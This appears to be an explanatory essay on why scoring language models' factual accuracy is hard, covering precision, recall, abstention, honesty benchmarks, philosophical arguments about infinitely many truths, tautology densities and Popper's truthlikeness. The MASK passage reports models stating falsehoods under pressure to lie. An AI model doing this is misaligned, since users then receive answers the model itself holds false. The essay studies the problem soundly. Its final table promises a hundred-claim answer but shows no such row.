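# Scoring the factual accuracy of language models when the possible claims are infinite

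## What it means to score a model's factual accuracy

The factual accuracy of a language model (a program, like those behind ChatGPT, that produces text in reply to a prompt) is how well its assertions agree with the facts. Developers publish accuracy figures when they release a model, researchers use them to compare models, and some policy proposals would set minimum levels. Measuring accuracy takes more decisions than it might seem, because a model could make an unlimited number of statements about the world, and two models rarely make the same ones.

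Different valid measures of accuracy can rank the same two models differently. Suppose someone asks two models about the life of Marie Curie. Model A makes five safe statements, such as that she was a physicist and came from Warsaw, and all five are true. Model B makes forty detailed statements, with many dates and names of colleagues, and four are false. If the evaluator measures the share of statements that are true, A scores 100% and B scores 90%. If the evaluator has a list of 50 facts that a full answer would contain, and every true statement from either model is on it, A covers 10% of the list and B covers 72%. If the evaluator checks only whether an answer is free of error, A passes and B fails. Someone who will repeat the answer unchecked has reason to choose A, while a biographer who checks everything anyway has reason to choose B.

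Real models show the same thing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the document in which the company describes its testing of the GPT-5 models of 2025, covers four models whose answers OpenAI checked on real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing switched on:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
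| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The older model o3 ranks first on correct claims and last on answers with a major error. gpt-5-main ranks second on both error measures and last on correct claims.

### Propositions, claims and affirming

A declarative sentence is a string of words that expresses a proposition, and the proposition is what is true or false. "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" and "Poland's capital is Warsaw" express the same proposition. A single sentence can also express different propositions, as "It is raining" does when said in Oslo on Monday and in Lima on Tuesday. Evaluators rely on this distinction whenever they test a model with reworded questions. The instructions in *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) for writing such rewordings are to find the one central proposition in a question and its answer, then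 produce variants with the "same truth conditions, no new sub-questions".

A claim is a proposition that a model puts forward as true in an answer. Much of what models write doesn't meet this definition, such as the propositions in a villain's speech in a story. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 models recognise this difference in a human speaker. "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" is absurd when somebody asserts it, because asserting something normally represents the speaker as believing it or having grounds for it. It isn't absurd when a pupil reads the first half off a worksheet and adds the second half as a comment. The models accepted the sentence 40 percentage points more often in the worksheet case than when it was asserted, and 53 points more often when they reasoned before answering. This is some evidence that a model acting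 as judge can tell a claim from a recital, at least in short textbook cases. The ability may be limited to familiar examples, though, because the Qwen models and Claude Haiku named Moore, the philosopher who first described the puzzle, in more than 89% of their reasoning traces.

Zheng and colleagues note that philosophers dispute whether a model can assert anything. The word "affirm" avoids this dispute. A model affirms a proposition if it states the proposition as a claim or answers yes when asked whether the proposition is true. Affirming a proposition in this sense does not imply that the model has any inner belief about it.

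The same model can affirm a proposition under one prompt and fail to affirm it under another. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) focuses on questions that a model answers correctly in one wording but incorrectly in another with the same meaning. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) compares the answers Qwen, Llama and Gemma models give when asked whether a claim is true and when asked whether it is false. The two answers should be complementary, but even when the models could see the evidence, they were exactly so in only 215 of 288 pairs for Qwen and 210 of 288 for Llama. For every model, this mismatch was larger than the one caused by rewording alone.

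Suppose a model outputs "yes" for seven of ten wordings of a proposition. It counts as affirming the proposition under a majority rule, but not under a rule that requires all ten answers to be "yes". So the set of propositions the model affirms is undefined until an evaluator fixes the prompts and the rule.

### Accuracy and honesty

Factual accuracy is how well a model's claims match the facts, whereas honesty depends on whether the model holds those claims true. A model that sincerely repeats an error is honest but inaccurate, and one that asserts something it holds false is dishonest even if the assertion happens to be right.

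Measuring a model's honesty requires some estimate of what it believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, infer this from whether the model answers consistently. Each of their 1,500 examples has a proposition with a known answer, for instance that the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. They first give the model a prompt that creates an incentive to lie, such as a request for a press statement. Then they ask about the same proposition three times in neutral terms, adding two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. A second model extracts the value that the first commits to in each answer. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's "belief"; otherwise, the model is treated as having no belief on the point. The researchers count a statement under pressure as a lie if it differs from the belief, and they measure accuracy by whether the belief matches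 the known answer.

Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of the examples and Grok 2 in 63%. The correlation may well be different for models released after early 2025, but the distinction between accuracy and honesty does not depend on it. Ren and colleagues complain that developers present accuracy benchmarks as tests of honesty. They mean benchmarks such as *TruthfulQA*, by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), a set of 817 questions written to elicit popular misconceptions.

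In MASK, accuracy refers only to a model's answers to neutral questions. If factual accuracy covers everything a model affirms, false statements made under pressure also count against it, and a model could do very well on neutral questions but much worse in use.

### Three naive measures and their practical relatives

Write *A* for the set of propositions that a model affirms and *T* for the set of all true propositions. The overlap, *A* ∩ *T*, holds the truths that the model affirms. Three measures of the whole model then suggest themselves:

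1. The number of truths affirmed: |*A* ∩ *T*|.
2. The share of affirmed claims that are true: |*A* ∩ *T*| / |*A*|.
3. The share of all truths that the model affirms: |*A* ∩ *T*| / |*T*|.

They are naive because they don't limit the subject matter and they count every proposition as one. If *T* were finite, the first and the third would always give the same ranking of two models, since *T* is the same for every model. The second can reverse that ranking, as it does for Models A and B.

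In practice, evaluators measure accuracy over a finite set of claims or facts. Factual precision is the share of claims in a given set of answers that are true or that the consulted evidence supports. Factual recall is the share of facts in a reference set that an answer states. In the invented case, A has 100% precision and 10% recall, and B has 90% precision and 72% recall.

A fairly long answer can have high precision and still be poor. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), an early method for scoring biographies claim by claim, gives the example of a short biography of Mary I of England. Its statements about her parents, her exclusion from the succession and her half-brother's reign are correct, but it never mentions how she got back into the line of succession and became queen, which is surely what a reader would want to know. Precision does not measure that omission, and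 recall does so only if the reference set includes the missing fact.

A model can also abstain, for instance by saying "I don't know", so whoever scores it must decide whether to count the questions it didn't answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of them, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The older model is slightly more accurate over all questions, but over the questions attempted, the newer model scores about 46% and the older about 24%. Min and colleagues leave abstentions out of their average, so a model can raise its score by abstaining on hard cases, and they recommend publishing the abstention rate next to the score.

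### Why anyone wants a single score

All these numbers could be published side by side. The pressure for a single figure comes mostly from people who must decide which model to buy, whether a new version is an improvement, or whether a system is fit for release. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) make the fullest case for judging whether systems are fit for release. They worry that AI systems could tell personalised falsehoods to millions of people, and that the rules against human lying would not apply to AI because they often depend on an intention to deceive. They propose standards for AI speech, with adjudication bodies to rule on disputed statements and certification bodies to assess whole systems before and after deployment.

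"Truthful AI" favours a standard of truthfulness, which requires what a system says to be true, whatever the system believes. The paper prefers this to honesty partly because nobody then has to settle what it means for an AI system to believe something. It also argues that if false statements are advantageous and the only check is whether the system believes them, developers have an incentive to build systems that believe convenient falsehoods. Since no system can be perfectly truthful, the working rule is to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system of its time should have recognised as too likely to be false. With quantitative measures, the minimum acceptable level of truthfulness could rise over the years.

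Adjudication doesn't need a single score, because it deals with one statement at a time. Certification needs at least a threshold for the whole system, and therefore a rate of some kind. Evans and colleagues consider counting falsehoods per claim, per word, per question and per conversation, and they point out that dividing by claims rewards a system for making many obvious true ones. In the invented case, if Model B adds forty trivial truths to its answer, its rate of falsehood drops from 10% to 5% with every error still in place. They also observe that a silent system trivially meets their definition of truthfulness, so a certifier who checked only that what is said is true would have to certify it. In a note, they set this demand beside its converse, that what is true would be said. The two demands are the second and third naive measures in ordinary language.

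### True and judged supported

No evaluator has a complete list of truths to compare answers with, and Evans and colleagues accept that every mechanism for judging truth will make errors. In practice, evaluators check whether a chosen source supports a claim. Min and colleagues explicitly check whether Wikipedia supports each statement in a biography, not whether the statement is "globally true or false". Their definition assumes that there is no debate about whether the source supports a statement and that the source does not contradict itself.

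A claim can fail this test without being false. Min and colleagues rechecked 30 claims from PerplexityAI, a search-based system, that their annotators had marked as unsupported. A single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the claim in 13 of the 30. Seven more were marked unsupported because Wikipedia did not mention something that it presumably would have mentioned had it been true, such as the actress Julia Faye's part in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Such an omission is decent evidence against a film credit but weak evidence against a gift to charity, which was another of the seven. Three were annotator errors, typically because the information was missing from the person's own page. One case showed that a source can also support a false claim, because Wikipedia was inconsistent about how many awards a person had won for a film, and the system repeated the incorrect version ("various" instead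 of one).

Someone also has to decide what a statement means before looking for support. Commenting on a summary of *Truthful AI* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader used two verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact to discuss Evans and colleagues' reliance on adjudicators. PolitiFact rated Donald Trump's statement that there were "no guns whatsoever" at the Capitol riot as false, and Joe Biden's statement that people vaccinated against the coronavirus "cannot spread it to you" as half true. Read literally, either statement is false if there is a single exception; read loosely, both mean "very few". The commenter thought either reading could be defended, but saw no case for reading one statement literally and the other loosely. A reply defended some difference in the ratings because "whatsoever" calls for the literal reading. That seems a fair point about English, but much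 still depends on how the judge interprets the wording.

When the judge is a model, the score depends on which model is used. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) reports scores for the same GPT-4 biographies under three automatic set-ups: 73.1, 59.9 and 50.1. The first two use the same model to split the text into claims but check those claims differently, so the checking alone accounts for the 13-point gap. The third changes the splitting as well. The ranking of ten models hardly changed, and the new scores had a correlation above 0.99 with each of the older sets. Scores of this kind are therefore better evidence of which model's biographies are more accurate than of what percentage of either model's claims is true.

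## Why infinitely many truths cannot simply be counted

The third naive measure divides the number of truths a model affirms by the total number of truths. This can't be calculated because there are infinitely many truths. For example, 1 is less than 2, 2 is less than 3, and so on. Narrowing the subject doesn't help, even to a single fact such as Marie Curie's birth year. She was born in 1867, so she was also born before 1868, before 1869, and before every later year.

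Mathematicians compare the sizes of infinite sets by pairing their members. Someone who puts one cup on each saucer and has nothing left over knows, without counting, that there are as many cups as saucers. Two sets have the same cardinality if their members can be paired one to one with none left over. Each of the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, … can be paired with its double in the even numbers 2, 4, 6, …, so the two sets have the same cardinality, even though the even numbers are only some of the whole numbers.

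Removing members from an infinite set doesn't always make it smaller. For example, the list "1 is less than 2", "2 is less than 3" and so on is the same size without its first thousand entries. The first entry of the full list pairs with the first remaining entry, the second with the second, and so on, so every entry in both lists has a partner.

A set is countably infinite if its members can be paired one-to-one with the whole numbers. The sentences of a language are countably infinite because each is a finite string from a finite set of characters, so they can all be listed, shortest first. Some infinite sets, such as the real numbers, are too large to list, and the set of propositions may be too. The size of the infinity matters below only where the argument needs a list.

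### The argument from ignorance

Treanor (2013), in *The Measure of Knowledge*, argues from these facts that how much a person knows is not a matter of how many truths they know. The argument is easiest to see for ignorance:

1. There are infinitely many truths.
2. A person knows finitely many of them, both at the age of ten and as an adult.
3. Taking finitely many members from an infinite set leaves a set of the same cardinality. So the adult is ignorant of exactly as many truths as the child was.
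4. The adult is less ignorant than the child was.
5. Therefore how ignorant someone is does not consist in the number of truths they don't know.

Premise 1 is hard to deny. Premise 2 is a concession to Treanor's opponents, who think that beliefs are finite in number. Some theories of the mind imply that everyone has a countable infinity of beliefs. On those theories counting fails even sooner, because all countable infinities are the same size and everyone would therefore know the same amount.

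Against premise 4, a critic could say that amounts of ignorance are often incomparable, as when one mathematician specialises in topology and another in set theory. Treanor doubts this, but even if it is true, the argument needs only one clear comparison. For example, a person who has forgotten everything except some facts about their home town is clearly more ignorant than they were before.

A better objection is that by "less ignorant" people probably often mean knowing more of the things that matter, and there might be only finitely many of those. But then somebody has to decide which things matter before the comparison can be made.

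Treanor's *Truth and Epistemic Value* gives a second version that compares texts. A tourist pamphlet about Dirleton Castle in Scotland has 37 sentences. If everything in it and in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* is true, the encyclopedia obviously contains more truth. The "alethic complement" of a text is a work that contains every truth the text leaves out. The pamphlet leaves out more, so its complement contains more truth than the encyclopedia's does. Yet both complements contain infinitely many truths, and if each original states only finitely many, the truths in one complement can be paired one-to-one with those in the other, so the two infinities are equal. One body of truth can therefore be larger than another without containing a greater number of truths. This version also answers the objection that ignorance is a mere absence and has no size, because the complements are themselves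 bodies of truth.

Models A and B from the invented Curie example also left out the same number of truths, although A stated 5 and B stated 36. No developer could truthfully say that a new model leaves out fewer truths than the old one, however much better it was.

### How one difference becomes infinitely many

Counting errors runs into a related problem. Vander Laan, in *Counterpossibles and Similarity*, considers the proposal that two possible worlds are more alike the fewer propositions they differ on. A possible world here is a complete way that things could be, so that every proposition is either true or false in it. The proof that this proposal fails is short:

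1. Let *V* and *W* be two different worlds. They differ on at least one proposition *P*. Say that *P* is "It rained in Oslo on Monday", true in *V* and false in *W*.
2. Take any proposition *Q* on which the worlds agree, such as "Paris is the capital of France". They must differ on "*Q* if and only if *P*". In *V*, where *P* is true, this compound has the same truth value as *Q*. In *W*, where *P* is false, it has the opposite one.
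3. Each *Q* gives its own compound, so there are at least as many differences as agreements. If *d* is the number of differences and *s* the number of agreements, *s* ≤ *d*.
4. The worlds either agree or differ on each proposition, so *s* + *d* = *κ*, where *κ* is the number of all propositions.
5. Adding an infinite cardinal to itself changes nothing, just as the odd and the even numbers together are no more numerous than the even ones. So *d* = *d* + *d* ≥ *s* + *d* = *κ*. As *d* cannot exceed *κ*, *d* = *κ*.

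Any two worlds that differ at all therefore differ on as many propositions as there are. (Treanor quotes step 2 with "if *Q* then *P*". That compound gives a difference only when *Q* is true in both worlds, while "if and only if" takes care of the shared falsehoods as well.)

A model whose yes-or-no answers formed a complete and consistent picture of the world, wrong only about the rain in Oslo and whatever depends on it, would give infinitely many wrong answers, as many as a consistent model that was wrong about geography, chemistry and all of history. Real models are less consistent than that, as the mismatched answers to "is it true?" and "is it false?" showed, but inconsistency hardly makes their errors easier to count.

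Vander Laan assumes only for the sake of the proof that some cardinal number counts all the propositions. There are at least as many propositions as there are cardinal numbers, and no cardinal number is large enough to count all the cardinals. If that is right, then, as Treanor points out in a note, the complements of the pamphlet and the encyclopedia have no cardinality, so the amount of truth in them cannot be a cardinality.

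Counting only basic facts would block the proof if someone could say which facts are basic. A claim like "Paris is the capital of France if and only if it rained in Oslo on Monday" would then not count as a separate fact.

### Shares of an infinite set

Percentages sometimes make sense for infinite sets even where counts don't. For example, half of the whole numbers are even, in the sense that the share of even numbers among the first *n* approaches one half as *n* grows. Perhaps a model's share of the truths could be defined the same way.

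Coverage is zero for every model that has made finitely many claims. In any ordering of the truths, Model B's 36 make up at most 36/*n* of the first *n*, and this fraction approaches zero as *n* grows. The same is true of Model A's five. Once the first *n* truths include all of both models' truths, B's share is always 7.2 times A's, but both shares still approach zero.

An evaluator cannot draw a truth uniformly at random from a countably infinite list to check whether the model affirms it, because no uniform probability exists on such a list. Every truth would need the same probability *p*. If *p* is greater than zero, any collection of more than 1/*p* truths has a total probability above 1, which is impossible. If *p* is zero, the probabilities of all the truths add up to 0 instead of 1.

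One option is to drop the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many separate items must add up to the probability of the whole. Limiting shares already break this rule. Grygiel, Idziak and Zaionc (2011) use them to measure sets of logical formulas in *How big is BCI fragment of BCK logic*, and note that each formula has a share of 0 while all formulas together have a share of 1.

Limiting shares have another defect, which is more serious for anyone keeping score: they depend on the order of the list. Take the true claims "1 is less than 2", "2 is less than 3" and so on, and call them t₁, t₂, t₃, …. Call the false claims "2 is less than 1", "3 is less than 2" and so on f₁, f₂, f₃, …. Suppose that a careless model answers yes to all of them. An evaluator who alternates them gets

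t₁, f₁, t₂, f₂, t₃, f₃, …

and the share of true claims tends to 1/2. An evaluator who takes two truths for every falsehood gets

t₁, t₂, f₁, t₃, t₄, f₂, …

and the share tends to 2/3. Neither evaluator has left anything out or used anything twice. Every claim appears exactly once on both lists, since f₁ turns up in third place on the second list, f₂ in sixth place, and so on. Putting the falsehoods only in places 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would bring the score to 100%. Other orders give any share between 0 and 1, or one that never settles down.

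Unequal probabilities avoid these problems, because 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … add up to 1. But whoever assigns the probabilities then decides which claims dominate the score.

### Putting the shortest sentences first

Ordering sentences by length seems less arbitrary than using either of the two lists above. There are only finitely many sentences of any given length, so an evaluator could calculate the share that are true at each length and see what value it approaches as length increases. Logicians have done something similar for small artificial languages.

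The formulas of these languages consist of variables such as *p* and *q*, which stand for sentences, and connectives such as → ("if … then") and ¬ ("not"). A formula of the form "if *p* then *q*" is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false. A tautology is a formula that is true whatever the truth values of its variables, as "if *p* then *p*" is. In classical propositional logic the tautologies are exactly the provable formulas. Eom (2020), in *Computing the density of tautologies in propositional logic*, remarks that merely counting them "is not interesting, since they are countably infinite". The informative quantity is their density:

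density = the limit, as *n* grows, of (tautologies of length *n*) / (all formulas of length *n*)

The question can also come up in practice. Aszalós and Herendi studied it in *Density of Tautologies in Logics with One Variable* (2012) because one of them was writing software for teaching logic and needed to generate formulas at random.

The density depends heavily on the number of variables. For a language with *k* variables and implication as its only connective, Grygiel and colleagues collect results that place the density between two bounds. The lower bound is (4*k* + 1)/(2*k* + 1)². The upper one is 1 − *k*(*k* − 1)/(*k* + 1)² − 2*k*(*k* − 1)²/(*k* + 2)⁴. Putting in some values of *k* gives:

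| Variables | Density at least | Density at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.6% | 100% |
| 2 | 36.0% | 76.2% |
| 10 | 9.3% | 17.8% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 1.14% |

For large *k*, both bounds are close to 1/*k*, so the share of logical truths among all formulas falls from over half to about one in a hundred only because the language has more letters.

The lower bound comes from simple tautologies, which are formulas that assume their own conclusion, such as "if *q*, then if *p*, then *p*". Fournier, Gardy and colleagues (2007) point out in *Classical and intuitionistic logic are asymptotically identical* that with many variables, the share of all tautologies is very close to this bound. Nearly every logical truth counted when formulas are ordered by length is then of this trivial kind.

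The density of tautologies also depends on which connectives the language has. Zaionc (2005), in *On the asymptotic density of tautologies in logic of implication and negation*, studies the language with one variable, implication and negation. Solving the equations for the one-variable languages gives a density of (5 + √5)/10, about 72.4%, with implication alone, and about 42.3% with negation added. Eom notes that other connectives, or an added symbol for a constant falsehood, would give different densities.

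Tautologies are true whatever the facts are, but an evaluator is more interested in sentences that happen to be true. The same method covers those. In the language with one variable, implication and negation, a formula is false if it negates a true formula or if it is an implication from a true formula to a false one. This rule gives an equation for the number of false formulas of each length. In the limit, the share of true formulas is 1/2 + 1/(2√13), about 63.9%, when *p* is true, and 1/2 + 1/(2√17), about 62.1%, when *p* is false. These shares are also the scores of a speaker who affirms every formula. The grammar largely determines them, since the only fact this language can describe is whether *p* is true, and that changes the score by less than two points.

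Sometimes the limit doesn't exist. Grygiel and colleagues define a formula's size as the number of times variables occur in it, and they consider the formulas in which every variable occurs an even number of times. With one variable and only implication, these include every formula of even size and none of odd size, so the share alternates between 100% and 0% as size increases. Under the other standard definition, which counts all formulas up to a given size, the share still alternates between roughly 80% and 20%.

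The share at a given length also depends on how length is defined. If length is the number of variable occurrences and the language has negation, then *p*, ¬*p*, ¬¬*p* and so on all have length 1, so there are infinitely many formulas of that length and the share is undefined. Eom avoids this by counting every variable and connective.

English is much less tidy than these languages. A proposition that takes five words in English may take three in Polish, and even within one language it can be restated at ever greater length. Ordering by length therefore orders sentences rather than the propositions that accuracy is about.

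### Comparing sets by inclusion

One way to compare infinite sets, without counting or ordering their members, is to check whether one contains the other. The whole numbers include all the even numbers and others too, so in that sense there are fewer even numbers, even though the two sets can be paired one to one. Similarly, one could call a model more accurate than another if it affirms every truth the other does, plus some more, without adding any falsehoods.

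Treanor accepts that comparison is easy when one set of known truths includes all of another, but finds such cases too rare to be helpful, since adults have forgotten some of what they knew at ten. The same problem arises with models. Even if Model B's 36 truths about Curie include all five of Model A's, B also makes four false claims and A makes none, so inclusion doesn't show which model is more accurate.

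In the early 1960s, the philosopher of science Karl Popper defined closeness to the truth in terms of inclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he needed a definition because if science aims at truth and makes progress, but mostly replaces false theories with other false theories, then some false theories must be closer to the truth than others.

Popper's definition compares theories by their logical consequences, meaning everything that follows from them. According to Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025), theory A is at least as close to the truth as theory B if "all true consequences of B are consequences of A" and all false consequences of A are consequences of B. A is closer than B if, in addition, A has a true consequence that B lacks or B has a false one that A lacks.

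Suppose *X* is "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and she was born in 1870", and *Y* is "Marie Curie was born in Kraków and she was born in 1870". Both are false, because she was born in 1867, but *X* has the right city. A definition of closeness to the truth should rank *X* above *Y*.

Pavel Tichý and David Miller proved in 1974 that Popper's definition never ranks one false theory above another. The proof, following Oddie and Cevolani (2022), in *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails*, goes like this:

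1. Suppose that *X* and *Y* are both false and that *X* is closer to the truth. Then either *X* has a true consequence that *Y* lacks, or *Y* has a false consequence that *X* lacks.
2. Take the case where *X* has an extra true consequence *a* (the birthplace was Warsaw). Since *X* is false, it also has some false consequence *f* (the year was 1870). Then "*a* and *f*" is false, and it follows from *X*. It does not follow from *Y*, because *a* would then follow from *Y* too. So *X* has a false consequence that *Y* lacks, which the definition forbids.
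3. Take the case where *Y* has an extra false consequence *g* (the birthplace was Kraków). Then "if *f* then *g*" is true, because *f* is false, and it follows from *Y*, because *g* does. It does not follow from *X*. If it did, *g* would follow from *X* as well, since *f* does. So *Y* has a true consequence that *X* lacks, which the definition also forbids.
4. Both cases contradict the supposition, so *X* is not closer to the truth than *Y*.

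In the example, *X* gains a true consequence by getting the city right, but it also gains the false consequence that Curie was born in Warsaw in 1870. *Y* gets the city wrong and so gains the true consequence that if Curie was born in 1870, she was born in Kraków.

The definition still ranks some true theories above others, but Popper needed it to compare false ones. He responded that his view of science required only an intuitive idea of false theories getting closer to the truth, a reaction that Mapping Ignorance calls disappointing. That position may be defensible for a philosopher of science, but an evaluator can't use it, because an evaluator has to say which of two models scored higher and by what rule.

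Comparing differences by inclusion also fails for complete pictures of the world, because it never ranks one possible world as more like the actual one than another. To show this, Vander Laan supposes that world 3 differs from world 1 on every proposition that world 2 does, and on others as well. Let *P* be a proposition that is false in world 1 and true in the other two, and *Q* one that is true only in world 3. Then "if *P* then *Q*" is true in worlds 1 and 3 but false in world 2. So world 1 differs from world 2 on a proposition on which it agrees with world 3, which contradicts the supposition.

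All these proofs depend on counting compounds such as "*a* and *f*" or "if *f* then *g*" as much as any other proposition. Later theories of truthlikeness restrict which consequences count, or compare the theory directly with the actual world. The proofs also assume that a theory includes everything that follows from it. A model that writes that Curie was born in Warsaw has not written the infinitely many consequences of that claim. A finite list of the claims it did write can contain every claim on another model's list.

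### Counting only what a model affirms

The best defense of counting is that a person makes only finitely many assertions in a lifetime, and a model gives only finitely many answers before its developer retires it.

The reply works for the claims a model actually makes. Model B's precision is 90% regardless of the order in which its 40 claims are read, and it is easy to draw one of them at random with an equal probability of 1/40 each. The second naive measure, the share of affirmed claims that are true, therefore still works as long as "affirmed" means "stated in these answers". Evaluators compute factual precision this way, so the arguments about infinity don't apply to it.

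The problems with counting infinitely many truths apply once the claims a model has "affirmed" include everything it would say yes to if asked, because the possible questions are unlimited. The philosopher Donald Davidson met this problem when he proposed that an interpreter should understand speakers so as to maximise agreement with them. As Treanor recounts, Davidson then conceded that "optimize" might be the better word because there are infinitely many sentences.

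A limit on the length of questions makes the set finite but not manageable. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments it reads and writes) and that questions can be up to 20 tokens long. There are then about 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings, and realistic figures would give even more. Only about one string in 100,000 is shorter than 20 tokens, and hardly any are sensible questions, so a uniform random sample would consist almost entirely of 20-token gibberish.

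The reply does not help measure coverage either. A model's own claims may be finite, but the truths it could have stated are infinite, so an evaluator has to choose a finite reference set before factual recall can be calculated. The invented list of 50 facts about Curie favoured Model B. Another list of 50 equally true facts might contain all five of A's facts and only two of B's, giving A a recall of 10% and B 4%.

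Even when the set of claims is finite, it can be unclear what counts as one claim. For example, "Marie Curie's birthplace was Warsaw and her birth year was 1870" has a precision of 0% if it is counted as one false claim, but 50% if it is split into one true claim and one false one.

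## Whether statements divide into units that can be counted

Counting truths requires a unit even when the text is finite, but the obvious units don't work. The sentence about Curie's birthplace and birth year showed why a unit is needed.

In *Truth and Epistemic Value*, Treanor tests several possible units on a castle pamphlet and an encyclopedia. Sentence counts depend on how the text is divided. The encyclopedia has many tens of thousands of sentences and the pamphlet has 37, but if a publisher joined the whole encyclopedia into one sentence, the pamphlet would count as containing 37 times as much truth. Word counts also depend on phrasing, because a writer can replace "medieval fortress" with a long account of what a fortress is and what makes one medieval. If there is a limit to how much a text can be shortened or lengthened, the amount of content seems to set that limit, so the amount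 of content can't consist in the number of words.

Treanor's next example is "Francis is a bachelor", about Pope Francis. This looks like one truth, but "Francis is adult and Francis is male and Francis is unmarried" expresses the same thing and looks like three. A model that calls a married man a bachelor therefore has a precision of 0% if the statement counts as one claim, or 67% if it counts as three.

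It is hard to treat the longer version as showing the real number, because its parts seem to split further, as Treanor explains in *Atoms and Knowledge*. "I am wearing a blue jacket and black shoes" contains more truth than "I am wearing a blue jacket", and a person who thinks that more truth always means more truths will say that the longer sentence expresses two. But "I am wearing a blue jacket" also seems to contain more truth than "I am wearing a jacket", which contains more than "I am wearing something", which contains more than "Something stands in some spatiotemporal relation to something else". By the same reasoning, each of these must split as well, and the truths can't be counted until the splitting ends.

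### Logical atomism

Several philosophers of the early twentieth century thought that the analysis of a statement eventually ends, a view Bertrand Russell named logical atomism. In the *Tractatus*, Ludwig Wittgenstein held that every proposition has exactly one complete analysis, which ends in elementary propositions that each assert one atomic fact. Susan Stebbing told the British Academy in 1933 that each step of an analysis replaces a sentence with another that shows more clearly how many elements the fact has, and that the last step reaches a set of "basic facts".

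If this were right, an evaluator could rewrite any text in atomic sentences, delete the repetitions and count what remained. The count would no longer depend on style. This would also explain why the encyclopedia contains more truth, since its text would attribute a greater number of simple properties to a greater number of simple objects.

Treanor calls this a beautiful vision but rejects it for two reasons. The first is that the existence of simple objects, simple properties and a vocabulary for them is "wildly speculative". Russell admitted that nobody experiences simples and that he only inferred them as the limit of analysis. Eugene Bronstein objected to Stebbing in 1934 that this inference was risky, because finding simpler and simpler things doesn't show that anything is simple.

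The other reason applies even if the simples exist. According to the pamphlet, the castle is made of sandstone. To put that into atomic sentences, the translator would have to write out what sandstone ultimately is, and the pamphlet doesn't contain that information, even implicitly. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought that anyone who calls a seal gold affirms all the properties gold is known to have. Treanor agrees that the word "gold" compresses a great deal of information, but denies that it is obvious how much or that it is easy to unpack.

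I think the sandstone objection is more serious for scoring, because an atomic count would give a model credit for geological claims it never made.

An evaluator can still choose a unit by convention, as designers do when they build software that splits answers into atomic claims. The counts may then be repeatable, but a claim is "atomic" only in the sense that the software does not split it further.

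### Whether beliefs can be counted

Philosophers have raised the same doubt about people. Donald Davidson wrote that "there is no useful way to count beliefs". He concluded that the idea that most of a person's beliefs are true, which is the second naive measure applied to a person, has no clear meaning.

Michael Williams, whom Treanor quotes in *The Measure of Knowledge*, compares asking how many beliefs he has to asking how many drops of water are in a bucket. He believes that his dog is in the garden. Does he also believe that it is not in the house, not in the basement and not in Siberia, or does the original belief include all that?

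David Lewis reached a similar conclusion by supposing that the mind represents the world as a map does. A map of Melbourne shows the suburb of Collingwood east of the suburb of Fitzroy. If the same information were written in sentences, someone might be able to tear out a piece of the paper with exactly that content. But any piece of the map that shows Collingwood east of Fitzroy also shows that they are adjacent, and something of their size and shape. If beliefs are like this, Lewis said, "beliefs" is a "bogus plural", which, like "the blues", does not refer to separate things that can be counted.

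Robert Stalnaker replied that Lewis had confused a representation with what it represents. Even if the head contains one map-like structure, that structure determines many propositions that the person believes, and "beliefs" refers to those propositions.

Treanor accepts the distinction but thinks that the difficulty returns for the propositions. He takes an example from Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic: "Because ice is less dense than water, it floats on water." Someone who believes this believes that

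1. ice is less dense than water,
2. anything less dense than water floats on water, and
3. ice floats on water.

The other two thoughts together already contain the third. Counting the whole sentence as well gives four different thoughts, but it would be odd to say that someone who believed only these had exactly four beliefs.

Frege also explained that counting requires a concept that determines where one thing stops and the next begins. The concept "letter in the word 'three'" does this, but "red" doesn't, since a person can cut up a red cloth in any number of ways and every piece is still red. Treanor suggests that what a person believes can likewise be divided in any number of ways, though he offers this as a serious worry rather than a proof.

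The map argument doesn't apply directly to a model's written answers, because they come in sentences, but it might apply to whatever inside the model produces them. Frege's sentence about ice is a problem for counting units in both cases.

### Counting what follows from the claims

A natural response is to count only logically independent claims, meaning that any combination of them could be true while the rest are false. The evaluator would then leave out the third thought about ice, because it follows from the others.

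An invented example shows why some such restriction is necessary. Suppose a model's answers include ten independent claims, nine true and one false. Anyone who affirms these claims is also committed to what follows from them, including every claim formed by joining some of them with "and" or with "or". There are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 ways to choose one or more of the ten.

An answer that makes nine true claims and one false one is 90% accurate if the evaluator counts each claim once. The evaluator could instead count every combination of one or more claims, of which there are 1,023. If the claims in each combination are joined with "and", the result is true only when the false claim is left out, so 2⁹ − 1 = 511 combinations are true, or about 50%. If they are joined with "or", the result is false only when the false claim stands alone, so 1,022 are true, or 99.9%. The answer's accuracy therefore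 depends on which of its consequences the evaluator counts.

The ranking of two answers can change as well. The table adds Model B's forty claims about Curie, assuming that they are independent, and another invented answer with a hundred claims:

| Answer | Claims true | Conjunctions true | Disjunctions true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 true, 1 false | 90% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 36 true, 4 false (Model B) | 90% | 6.3% | over 99.9% |
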